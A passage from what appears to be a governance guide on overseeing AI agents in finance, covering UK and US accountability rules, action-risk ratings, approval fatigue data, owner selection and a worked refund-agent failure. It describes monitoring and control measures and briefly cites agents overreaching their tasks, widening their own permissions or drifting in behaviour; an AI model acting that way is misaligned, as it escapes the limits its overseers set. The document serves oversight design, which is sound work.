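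No firm that responded to the review wanted to change the accountability model or used AI as a reason to ask for less personal accountability. They wanted the FCA to explain what reasonable steps would mean. Their responses aren't strong evidence that the model will cope with autonomous AI, since few firms have much experience at level 5.

Mills recommended that the FCA monitor how far firms move towards levels 4 and 5, and clarify how its rules apply there. He also wanted firms to be able to show how their controls work in operation. This would include monitoring the system's behaviour, testing it before and after launch, and detecting when it goes outside its expected limits. The manager of the savings agent could do all of this without examining each transfer. She would be accountable for the agent's limits and for what happened when it crossed them.

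Mills also thinks better technology may reduce the difficulty, either because future models are less opaque or because testing tools improve. That is possible, but a firm deploying an agent this year has to rely on existing tools.

### What the FCA counts as good and poor practice

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), partly in response to Mills. The document collects examples from the FCA's supervision of firms, its engagement with the industry and its AI testing programmes. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the document creates no new regulatory expectations, and firms should judge what is proportionate to their own use of AI.

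The FCA's examples of good governance include continuous monitoring, clear routes for escalating problems and trained oversight staff, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the AI risks in their own areas, and get expert help where they need it. Human oversight should be more than a formality. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes one firm that had set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI before deployment.

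In the poor examples, some firms launched AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate the problem or challenge a decision, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving a use of AI, or did not adapt their monitoring when the system changed. An organisation can avoid the first failure by naming an owner and a person to monitor each system before launching it.

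Mondaq adds that the FCA will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for their deployment. The firm can structure these roles in different ways and give them to different people. It can't give either role to the vendor, because a firm remains responsible for its customers' outcomes even when it uses somebody else's model, as Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) emphasises.

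BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complained that the publication shed little light on what the regulator expects. He has a point, because a manager told to take reasonable steps to understand AI risks still doesn't know how much testing is enough. She can probably learn more from the TSB notice about what could get her fined, because it describes specific things that one person failed to do.

### American banks and federal agencies

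The United States has no general equivalent of the British regime for AI in banks. Its bank regulators have relied largely on guidance about *model risk*, the risk of losses or bad decisions from a faulty or misused model. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the best-known guidance, SR 11-7, in 2011. Under SR 11-7, the business unit using a model was responsible for its risks, and other staff were to validate it independently. The people who controlled model risk were to have the authority to restrict a model's use.

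SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", which it described as critical analysis by objective, informed people who could bring about changes. It said this requires incentives, competence and influence. A junior validator who understands a model but cannot get a meeting with the head of trading has competence but lacks influence.

The US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with less prescriptive guidance that leaves generative and agentic AI outside its scope. A bank can still sensibly use the old division between owners and challengers for an AI agent. But the guidance does not name an accountable executive for the agent, and it does not have the force of law.

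In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum, M-25-21, that requires each federal agency to retain or designate a chief AI officer. This officer advises the agency's leaders, promotes the use of AI and helps manage its risks. Large agencies must also have a governance board chaired by a deputy secretary or an equivalent official.

The strictest duties apply to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where feasible, a fail-safe. An agency that cannot meet the requirements must stop using the system unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver.

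The chief AI officer can grant a waiver only after determining in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. She must also track waivers and report them to the Office of Management and Budget. In effect, she holds an important part of the right to act. The White House has described chief AI officers as advocates for AI, which fits awkwardly with deciding when to waive its safeguards. Reporting the waivers helps, but an agency could also ask someone with no AI adoption target to review them first.

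Naming a chief AI officer does not determine who monitors each system. A benefits agency could have an excellent chief AI officer and still have nobody checking the error rate of its claims software.

### Does personal liability help?

Mills makes a good argument for holding individuals liable. In a race to adopt AI, a firm might treat fines as a cost of growing quickly. An executive is less likely to accept that risk if the regulator can also penalise her. Abarca's fine was only about a six-hundredth of the joint penalty on TSB, but he also had to worry about his reputation and career.

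Experiments give some reason to think that accountability makes people more careful with machines. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. However, justifying decisions to an experimenter is very different from facing a fine years later. The PRA published its notice on Abarca almost five years after the migration.

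Evidence from the regime is limited. The PRA reports a widespread view that the regime has made firms safer, but the PRA helps to run it. The PRA's *Evaluation of SMCR 2020* (2020) did not cover firms that only the FCA regulates, such as asset managers and financial advisers. It is also hard to know how many bad decisions the regime has prevented, or how the same firms would have behaved without it.

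One drawback is defensive paperwork. A manager who fears an investigation has a reason to collect signatures from everyone below her, whether or not they have checked anything. Knight Capital had plenty of signed certificates but no procedure for stopping its router. The TSB decision discourages this practice somewhat, because the PRA penalised a manager for relying on that kind of reassurance. A nervous manager might respond by seeking better evidence, or she might only ask for longer letters of assurance.

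The British government aims to halve the burden of the regime while keeping individual accountability, according to its 2026 *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*. Among other changes, it plans to cut the number of roles that need a regulator's approval in advance. This would save time on appointments, but it would not clarify which records the manager of an AI system needs.

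Liability could also deter competent people. An engineer who understands AI well has plenty of other job options, and may refuse a job in which she could be fined for a model her firm did not build. Those who accept may be too cautious, since a regulator is more likely to investigate a harmful launch than a decision not to launch a useful fraud detector. It is unclear how often this happens. The reasonable-steps standard should make it less common, but only if managers know fairly well what the steps are.

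On balance, personal liability seems worth having for senior people who control the budget, the launch date and the choice of vendor. It makes much less sense for an analyst who reviews 200 outputs a day and cannot delay the launch or hire a colleague. If the firm names her to protect the executives above her, she becomes a scapegoat, and the people who can fix the system have less reason to do it.

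## Deciding which AI actions need approval and which need monitoring

An analyst who reviews 200 outputs a day cannot give each one much thought, so somebody has to decide which of an AI system's actions she should review. An organisation can do this by listing what the system can do, rating each action and choosing a control for it. The organisation should rate actions separately, because the same customer-service agent may be able both to look up an order and to close an account.

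### Listing and rating the actions

The list of actions should come from the system's actual permissions, because a description of its purpose will leave some out. An agent meant for refund questions may log in through an account that can also delete customer records. If the agent doesn't need to delete records, the engineers should remove that permission, which is safer and takes less work than reviewing each deletion.

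For each remaining action, the organisation asks how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, how fast the harm could build up and how easily someone would notice.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic combined harm and reversibility in one scale from 0 to 10 for its programming agent. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. It is better to assess harm and reversibility separately when choosing a control, because harmful mistakes that staff can reverse need quick detection, while irreversible ones need a check beforehand.

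Speed depends on how soon an action takes effect and how often the system can repeat it. A clerk who misreads the refund policy might make ten bad payments in a morning, but an AI agent that misreads it could make hundreds.

Errors are easier to notice in some fields than in others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that software errors surface quickly because a program can check the output, while legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. Whether anyone reports an error also depends on who gains from it. A customer will probably complain if an agent wrongly refuses a refund, but may keep quiet if it pays the refund twice.

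Irreversible actions may be fairly rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. But Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where programmers can often restore an earlier version. The share is probably higher for an agent that pays out money and emails customers.

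### Five controls

The organisation then gives each action one of five controls:

1. No review. The software records the action, but nobody routinely reads the record.
2. Later sampling. A person checks a random selection of actions after they have taken effect.
3. Live monitoring with a stop. Someone watches the system as it runs, with alarms to help, and can halt it.
4. One prior approval. The action waits until a person agrees to it.
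5. Two prior approvals. The action waits until two people have separately agreed to it.

Actions that are monitored live, reviewed by sampling or not reviewed at all go ahead without anyone's consent, so these options suit actions where the organisation can tolerate a few mistakes. Prior approval suits actions where even one mistake would be serious. If people are unlikely to notice an error, the action needs a stronger control than the potential harm alone would justify. Mills expects retail finance to work in a similar way, with more automation for routine actions that are easy to reverse and stronger controls for high-value ones.

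An action can have more than one control. Someone should also sample approved actions to check how well the approvers are doing. A legal commentary on Mondaq recommends drawing these samples outside the normal review queue, so that reviewers cannot guess which outputs will get a closer look.

### A customer-service agent

Consider a customer-service agent that handles 2,000 refund requests in an eight-hour day, or about one every 14 seconds. On a typical day, 90 of the requests are for more than $200, and another 10 come from customers who also want to close their accounts. The organisation might sort the agent's actions like this:

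| Action | Harm from a mistake | Can staff undo it? | How fast could harm build up? | Who would notice? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | Very small | Nothing to undo | Slowly | Perhaps nobody | No review |
| Refuse a refund | Small | Yes, by paying later | Quickly | Usually the customer | Later sampling |
| Pay a refund of up to $200 | Small each time | Rarely | Quickly | Probably nobody | Live monitoring with a stop |
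| Pay a refund above $200 | Moderate | Rarely | More slowly, as there are few | Probably nobody | One prior approval |
| Close an account | Serious for the customer | Only partly | Slowly | The customer, perhaps weeks later | One prior approval |
| Widen its own permissions | Potentially very large | Staff can reset the permissions, but not everything the agent did with them | Very quickly | Perhaps nobody | Two prior approvals |

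If the agent paid only ten small refunds a day, reviewing a sample of them would be enough. It pays them faster than that, so a fault could cost a lot before anyone reviewed the next sample.

A change to the agent's own permissions needs the strongest control because the agent could use it to get around other controls, for example by raising its own refund limit. The agent should be able to request such a change but not make it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that, by default, blocks Claude Code from modifying its own permission settings.

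The organisation can sometimes change an action so that it needs less oversight. For example, if closing an account hid it for 30 days before deleting anything, staff could undo a mistake, and checking a sample of closures afterwards might be enough.

### How much work this makes

With the limit at $200, 100 requests a day, or 5% of the total, go to a person for approval. If each takes three minutes, that is five hours of work a day. If the organisation lowered the limit until 20% of requests needed approval, the work would take 20 hours a day. Requiring two approvers doubles the hours, so the second approver has to catch enough extra mistakes to justify the added time.

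| Share needing approval | Requests a day | With one approver | With two approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 hours | 10 person-hours |
| 20% | 400 | 20 hours | 40 person-hours |
| 100% | 2,000 | 100 hours | 200 person-hours |

Five hours of careful checking is close to a full day's work once the reviewer has taken breaks and answered colleagues' questions. Requests also tend to bunch together. If half of the 100 arrive within two hours, she has 150 minutes of work to do in 120, even though the daily total is manageable.

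At 20%, the organisation would need four reviewers who each spend five hours a day checking requests. If it has only one, she can properly check 160 requests in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 240 customers waiting. To clear the queue, she would have to cut her time on each request from three minutes to 72 seconds. Approving is usually quicker than investigating, so a reviewer who is behind may catch up by approving requests she should investigate, and her manager may see only that the queue is empty.

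Sampling takes much less time. Checking 40 of the other 1,900 requests would take two hours a day. But if the agent handles 1% of those requests wrongly, it makes 19 mistakes a day, and a day's sample has only about a one in three chance of including any of them. Over a five-day week the chance rises to about 87%, but by then the agent has made 95 mistakes. That may be acceptable if each mistake costs $30, but not if each one closes the wrong person's account.

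### How often people approve what an agent asks

The best figures on approval come from programming agents, which often ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, and its earlier figure was 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 400 requests a day, the refund reviewer would reach her fiftieth request within an hour.

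There are reasons to discount these numbers. Anthropic published them to support making an automated reviewer the default in its product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. A trained refund checker might do much better, but an organisation that believes this of its own checkers should test them.

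Many software practitioners admit they don't read every permission request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed 107 of them in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

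People outside the software industry also approve many AI actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. Thirty of them let the assistant telephone the airport, which seems harmless, but 12 let it read private messages. No real money or data was at stake, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help.

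Yan had another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the actions beyond the task later came up for a decision, the group approved 66.8% of them. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision until someone is busy, even though it feels cautious. An organisation should decide on as many actions as it can in advance, and require prior approval only where a person will have something to judge.

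Some approval requests give reviewers too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 reports, the prompt showed the command but did not explain what it would do to the files. Similarly, a refund reviewer needs to see the amount, the customer's complaint and any earlier refunds on the account, not just an order number and an "approve" button.

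### Sending fewer requests to people

If reviewers tire, sending them more requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated reviewers who become less reliable as their workload grows. In the simulation, sending every action for approval let more harm through than sending about two-thirds of them. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows how the problem could arise, but not how quickly real reviewers tire.

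The organisation should therefore set a maximum number of approvals per hour for each reviewer. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each request could in theory handle 20 an hour, so 15 might be a sensible maximum. Any requests beyond that should go to another trained person or wait. If this happens every day, the organisation needs more reviewers or a different refund limit.

Programming tools also cut the number of approval requests by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do elsewhere. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%. This depends on someone setting up the sandbox correctly. A refund agent has to send money out, so the closest equivalent might be a separate bank account that holds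 only one day's refunds.

An automated reviewer can also screen requests. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It let 116 through, and the human testers caught only six of these. Adding a tester after the automated reviewer would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, a very small improvement given that the tester would be interrupted all day.

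But in an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the automated reviewer missed 17%. In those misses, it usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

Commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer over which they have little or no control, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). Before relying on such a reviewer for refunds, an organisation should find out whether it can write the reviewer's rules itself. It should also decide when the software must hand over to a person. Claude Code hands over after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

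### How the owner's job changes

Mills's autonomy spectrum, which runs from operator to observer, shows how these choices change the owner's job. When employees are operators or collaborators, the owner mainly has to ensure that the AI tool is accurate and that staff know when not to rely on it. When employees are consultants, the owner should check how often they disagree with the AI's recommendations, because employees who never disagree may have stopped thinking about the recommendations.

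When employees approve an AI system's actions, the owner has to decide which requests reach a person and what that person sees. Mills warns that oversight can weaken if reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the AI. When employees only monitor the system, the owner is responsible for the limits on its actions, the alarms and the means of stopping it.

The refund agent operates at two of these levels. A person approves large refunds and observes small ones, so calling the whole system "human in the loop" would be misleading. According to the law firm TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, firms will need to be clear about what the person in the loop must do, what information she gets, when she can intervene, and how she records a challenge or escalates a problem.

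Individual users tend to move from approving actions to monitoring them as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic sees this as a shift towards active monitoring, which is plausible, but the figures do not measure whether people interrupted at the right moments. Within an organisation, turning on automatic approval widens the system's permissions, so the person with the right to act should make that decision, not a reviewer who is tired of approving requests.

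### When small actions add up

A serious objection to this procedure is that it rates actions one at a time, while harm may come from several actions together. A $190 refund is small, but ten to the same customer total $1,900, and no person approves any of them. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible has a similar weakness, because the company could examine each action only in isolation.

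The organisation can deal with part of this problem by limiting the total amount the agent can pay out. Suppose the agent normally pays about $5,000 an hour in small refunds. If a fault made it grant every small request at the maximum of $200, it would pay out about $47,500 an hour. A limit of $8,000 an hour would halt it after roughly ten minutes, even if nobody was watching. The organisation should also set limits for each customer, each bank account and each day, since smaller overpayments could continue without reaching the hourly limit. If it runs several copies of the agent, the limits should apply to their combined payments.

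A limit that halts a system automatically is often called a circuit breaker. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members suggested circuit breakers for certain higher-risk uses of AI, and thought that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms adopt agents. Members also worried that shutting off one system could hold up payments elsewhere. These views are not the Bank's policy. The refund agent's limit could avoid some disruption by halting payments while the agent keeps answering questions.

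Some sequences of actions are dangerous even when the amounts are small. Suppose the agent changes a customer's email address, pays a refund to a new card and then closes the account. Each of these could be an ordinary request, but together they look like someone stealing from the customer. The organisation could require a person to approve any refund that comes within a week of a change to the customer's contact or payment details. The software should also add up all the refunds on an order and compare the total with the $200 limit. Similarly, Anthropic's automated reviewer treats a chain of linked commands as one action and examines any program that the agent writes and then runs.

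Another approach is to have a person approve the agent's whole plan. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to engage more with plans, though they may reject one because they prefer a different method rather than because of safety concerns. Approving a plan also offers little protection unless the software prevents the agent from departing from it.

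Limits on totals and sequences catch only the patterns that someone anticipated. The Mondaq commentary describes a subtler failure, in which an agent's behaviour drifts while every action still looks acceptable. For example, an agent that aims for high customer satisfaction might learn to avoid difficult conversations instead of solving the problem. The refund agent might gradually start paying anyone who threatens to leave a bad review. To catch this, someone should regularly compare the agent's payment and refusal rates with those from testing, for each type of product and complaint. The random samples should also include some complete customer histories, because a reviewer who sees only single refunds could miss the pattern.

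## Choosing the accountable owner among product, legal and engineering

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of 118 firms that it ran with the FCA. Of the firms already using AI, 84% had at least one person accountable for their AI framework, roughly the firm's general rules for AI. For particular uses of AI and their outputs, 72% of firms held executive leadership accountable, 64% developers and data scientists, and 57% business users. Most firms named at least three people or bodies.

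A firm may be able to name three accountable owners for an AI system if each answers for something different. At a bank, the head of lending could answer for the decision to use a credit model, the developers for its code, and a loan officer for each loan. But if all three answer for "the model", each may expect another to notice that it has started refusing good customers. The published figures do not separate firms that divide accountability in this way from firms whose owners all answer for the same thing.

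The FCA and the Bank published their next survey on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% used AI, but most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 that answered the full questionnaire. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), business leaders and executive management were typically responsible for AI systems and their outputs. The survey also found that 84% of firms had a central governance or model-risk forum, but this does not show that the number of accountable people stayed the same.

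Firms reported stronger controls before launch than after. Human approval and supplier checks were common, but continued monitoring and periodic review were much less so. Many firms may therefore not know who is monitoring a system now, even if they know who approved it.

Both surveys rely on what firms said about themselves. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the 2026 survey was voluntary. Firms with well-organised arrangements may have been more willing to reply. The mix of firms also changed between the surveys.

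There is less evidence from outside finance. In a 2025 Wharton School survey of about 800 senior decision-makers at large American companies, around 60% said their company had a chief AI officer. Asana surveyed office workers the same year and found no agreement on who was responsible when an AI agent made a mistake. Many said that nobody was, or that they didn't know. Asana sells software for managing work, including AI agents, so it had an interest in the subject. Some employers may also have named an owner without telling the workers surveyed, but those workers still wouldn't know whom to contact if they noticed a fault.

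Some systems have no owner because nobody has listed them. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 92% of 300 banking leaders surveyed in 31 countries said at least one large language model at their bank had been developed or was operating outside formal governance. The figure needs some caution because SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products, helped produce the research. An organisation should still begin by listing its AI systems, including those inside services it buys, as Mondaq recommends.

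### What each candidate controls, knows and gains

An organisation can compare possible owners by asking what each controls, what each knows and what each gains if the system keeps running. For the refund agent, the answers might be:

| Candidate | Controls | Knows | Gains if the agent keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of customer service | Refund policy, staffing and the launch date | Which refunds are correct | A lot, because it cuts her costs |
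| Head of engineering | The code, the agent's access and the off switch | Whether the software is working | Something, if he has a target for uptime |
| Head of legal | Legal advice and contracts | What the law requires | Little |
| Chief AI officer | Company-wide standards, and sometimes budgets | How AI systems tend to fail | Often a lot, if the company judges her on adoption |
| Committee | Whatever its members can agree on | A good deal, but mostly at meetings | Depends on its members |

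Control matters most because it is the hardest of the three to supply after the owner is appointed. An owner who lacks knowledge can ask an engineer or a lawyer. If she gains too much from the system, the company can require someone else's consent to a launch. But an owner who can't delay the launch, change the refund policy or hire a reviewer would be answering for other people's decisions. Matthias makes the same complaint about unfair blame, but here the company could fix the problem by choosing a different owner.

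The best owner is usually the head of the business area that uses the system. For example, the head of customer service can tell the product team to wait, and she knows that a customer who returned a broken kettle should get a refund. But stopping the system for long would hurt her budget, so other people should have a say in the launch and decide whether to restart the system after a stop.

A product manager could own oversight instead, since he probably knows the agent better than anyone, but he may have no authority over the refund policy or the reviewers' workload. He will also often move to another product soon after the launch, which would leave the system without an attentive owner when, according to the 2026 survey, firms' controls are already weaker.

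### Why engineering can stop a system it cannot judge

Engineers can usually switch an AI system off faster than anyone else, which is a reason to make engineering the owner. But when an AI agent pays refunds, a payment that breaks the refund policy produces the same log entry as one that follows it. Engineers can see from the log that the agent paid 60 refunds in an hour without an error, but not whether the company owed any of the money.

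An engineer could learn the refund policy. But to be a good owner he would also have to run customer service, because he would need the authority to change the policy and to decide how many unhappy customers the company can accept in return for fewer bad payments.

Engineering is a better owner for systems whose results engineers can judge, such as an agent that writes code or moves work between servers. TSB's chief information officer was a sensible choice to answer for its migration, because the migration's success depended on whether the technology worked. For the refund agent, the engineers should have the right to stop it and be accountable for making sure the stop works, while someone else answers for whether the refunds are right.

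### Why legal should advise and not own

The case for making legal or compliance the owner is that they gain the least from the system and are used to saying no. In a small company, the lawyer may also be the only person who has read the rules on AI.

A lawyer who owns an AI agent would be advising on her own decisions. Suppose the company asks whether the agent may refuse refunds without human review. She should give legal advice she would be willing to defend to a regulator, but as the agent's owner she has already built the staffing plan around a yes. If a customer later sues, she may be defending the company while explaining her own conduct. In many legal systems, the confidentiality of legal advice does not extend to ordinary business decisions, so combining the two jobs can also lead to disputes over which of her emails the company must disclose.

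EU privacy law treats a similar combination of roles as a conflict of interest. Data protection officers may have other duties, but in a 2023 case about the German company X-FAB Dresden, the EU's Court of Justice held that they cannot also decide why and how their employer processes personal data. That ruling does not cover company lawyers who oversee AI, but its reasoning applies well to them, because people are poor judges of their own decisions.

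Legal also lacks control, since it cannot put more reviewers on the night shift or change what the agent does with a damaged parcel. It is better suited to blocking a launch on legal grounds and deciding when the company must notify a regulator. A small company that has no choice but to make its lawyer the owner should get outside advice on that system.

### A chief AI officer or a committee

A chief AI officer's title suggests ownership, but the officer often lacks the authority ownership requires. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior AI leaders, 100 of them in Britain. ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance* reports that only 16% of the British group had full authority over AI investment decisions, and 10% had total control over workforce strategy. IBM sells consulting to companies like theirs, and the British sample is small. Still, a chief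 AI officer who cannot hire reviewers for the refund agent is in much the same position as the lawyer.

She may also want the system to keep running. In the same survey, 73% of the British AI leaders felt their organisation's AI efforts risked falling behind competitors, and 77% thought risk, governance and compliance processes were slowing them down. Some of those processes may well be slow, but someone who holds this view is an odd choice to protect them.

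The number of systems also makes it hard for one person to oversee them all. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the median firm had nine uses of AI, but the median was 39 for large UK banks and 49 for large international ones. One person could perhaps follow nine systems closely. With 49, she would depend on other people to tell her when one went wrong, and they would be the real overseers. A chief AI officer can more usefully keep the list of systems, set the standards for testing them, and refuse to let a system run until it has an owner.

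A committee is useful for reviewing a launch because its members know different things. But it can't respond to an alarm at midnight, and if the agent fails, each member can say that the others agreed. A committee works much better as what Bovens calls a forum. The head of customer service would report to it every quarter on the agent's errors, its stops and any missed alarms, and the committee would question her and recommend consequences. This would also give the central forums, which 84% of firms reported having in 2026, a role between launches.

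### The three lines model

Many large organisations already divide people in this way under the *three lines model*. The first line runs an activity and manages its risks. The second line sets standards, gives expert help and challenges the first line's judgement. The third line is internal audit, which independently checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. For the refund agent, customer service and engineering would be in the first line, and risk, legal and compliance in the second.

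*Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) suggests how companies that develop AI could adopt the model. Schuett argues that it could help them find risks that no team covers, manage risks more effectively and give the board a better view of what managers are doing. For example, the company with the refund agent could find such a gap by listing each risk and the person in each line who deals with it, because it would easily notice an empty space beside "overpayments at night".

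The main objection is that the first line may leave risk to the second. A head of customer service who must send every proposal to the risk department can come to think her responsibility ends when it approves them, but the department sees only what she sends. The parliamentary commission whose complaints led to Britain's senior managers regime made a similar criticism in 2013. It said that the three lines had given banks a misplaced sense of security, blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability, and that risk and compliance staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money.

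AI could make this worse, because the second line may not understand what it is checking. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports on three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Second-line risk staff were cautious about AI, with a shortage of AI skills one possible reason, and their caution could delay deployment. Several participants thought that firms could not keep validating models in the usual way, by understanding how they turn inputs into outputs, without changes for generative and agentic AI. A product team could therefore wait two months for approval from someone who doesn't feel able to judge the system, and then treat that approval as proof that the system is safe.

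The company can reduce this danger by having the owner write and sign the risk assessment before anyone in the second line sees it. The risk manager's consent would then mean only that she found no reason in the evidence to block the launch, and the owner would remain accountable for the risk. Internal audit could check whether the arrangement works in practice by picking one night and asking who answered each alarm. A company too small to have internal auditors could ask a manager from another department to do this check.

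The model does not identify one owner, since customer service and engineering are both in the first line. It also does not specify who may stop the agent on a Saturday night, so the company needs something more detailed for that.

### A decision-rights matrix for the refund agent

A decision-rights matrix states, for each decision about a system, who decides, who must consent, who may veto and who is told. A decision that needs someone's consent waits until that person agrees, while one that someone may veto goes ahead unless that person objects. Many companies use a similar table called a RACI chart, which labels people as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. Its weak point is the label "consulted", which some people will read as a right to give advice and others as a right to refuse.

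Suppose the company now runs the refund agent at night and at weekends. A sound matrix might look like this, with a name and a telephone number behind each role:

| Decision | Who decides | Who must consent | Who may veto | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Head of customer service | Risk manager | Lawyer, on legal grounds | Engineering lead, finance controller |
| Wider permissions | Head of customer service | Risk manager | Anyone who may stop the agent, within one day | Lawyer, engineering lead |
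| Night monitoring | Night supervisor, who must answer alarms within 15 minutes | Nobody | Nobody | On-call engineer, if she does not answer |
| Stop | Shift supervisor or on-call engineer, each acting alone | Nobody | Nobody | Head of customer service, risk manager, lawyer |
| Restart | Finance controller | Risk manager | Nobody, though whoever stopped it may object | Head of customer service, shift supervisor |
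| Notify customers | Head of customer service | Lawyer | Nobody | Support staff |
| Notify regulators | Lawyer | Nobody | Nobody | Chief executive, head of customer service |

The head of customer service is the accountable owner, but she can't restart the agent, because her targets depend on it. The finance controller is a better choice to make that decision, since he doesn't want the company to pay refunds it doesn't owe. The head of customer service still has to answer for whether the whole arrangement works, including whether the night supervisor has time to look at the alarms.

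The lawyer can notify a regulator without anyone's consent, just as one person can stop the agent, because other people may have an interest in delay and the law may set a deadline. Under EU and British data protection law, for example, a company that discovers a reportable leak of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the authority. A regulated financial firm would have more to report, because the FCA has confirmed that its major-incident rules will cover significant AI failures and near-misses.

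A common faulty version looks reasonable at first:

| Decision | What the form says | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Product, with input from legal and engineering | "Input" could mean advice or a veto |
| Wider permissions | Engineering | The engineer who wants a change can approve it |
| Night monitoring | Engineering team | It gives no name and no hours |
| Stop | Product, after consulting legal | Nobody can stop the agent alone |
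| Restart | (blank) | Anyone with access can do it |
| Notify customers | Customer service | Nobody has to check the message |
| Notify regulators | Legal, if appropriate | Nobody has to tell legal what happened |

Every department appears on this form, which is probably why all of them were willing to sign it.

### A fault on Saturday night

At 11 p.m. on a Saturday, the supplier updates the agent's AI model, and the agent begins to grant almost every small refund request. About 60 requests arrive each hour. The agent normally pays out about $1,200 an hour on them and now pays $6,000, so the company is losing an extra $4,800 an hour. The refunds stay below the automatic limits, which the company set for busy weekdays. The agent also emails six customers other people's names and addresses.

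Under the sound matrix, an alarm goes off at 11:20 because the share of refund requests granted is far above normal for a Saturday. The night supervisor checks five of the refunds and finds that the policy forbids three of them. At 11:30 she halts payments but lets the agent keep answering questions. By then the company has lost about $2,400. She calls the on-call engineer, who finds the updated model and then the six emails, and they tell the lawyer before midnight.

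On Sunday morning the engineers restore the previous version, repeat the launch tests and write an explanation. The head of customer service wants the agent running by nine because customers are waiting. The finance controller and the risk manager agree to a restart at 2 p.m., after reading the test results. By then nearly 900 customers have waited for an answer about their refunds, or more if requests arrived faster that morning. The lawyer reports the leak that afternoon.

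Under the faulty matrix, only failed payments trigger the engineering team's alarms, and none of these payments fail. The on-call engineer checks the system at midnight and sees nothing wrong. At 12:40 a.m. a support worker notices strange refunds and tells him. He could switch the agent off in a minute, but the form assigns that decision to product, after consulting legal. The product manager wakes up at eight and emails the lawyer, who replies shortly before eleven. The agent stops at 11 a.m., after twelve hours and at least $57,600 in losses.

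Two hours later, another engineer sees the queue of waiting customers. The software is passing its technical tests and nobody is listed as responsible for restarting the agent, so he turns it back on with the faulty model still in place. Finance discovers this 20 hours later, at 9 a.m. on Monday. At the same hourly rate, the company has lost about another $96,000. A customer had complained at 9 a.m. on Sunday about receiving a stranger's address, but legal doesn't hear of it until 3 p.m. on Monday. If the 72 hours began with that complaint, the company has already used 30 of them.

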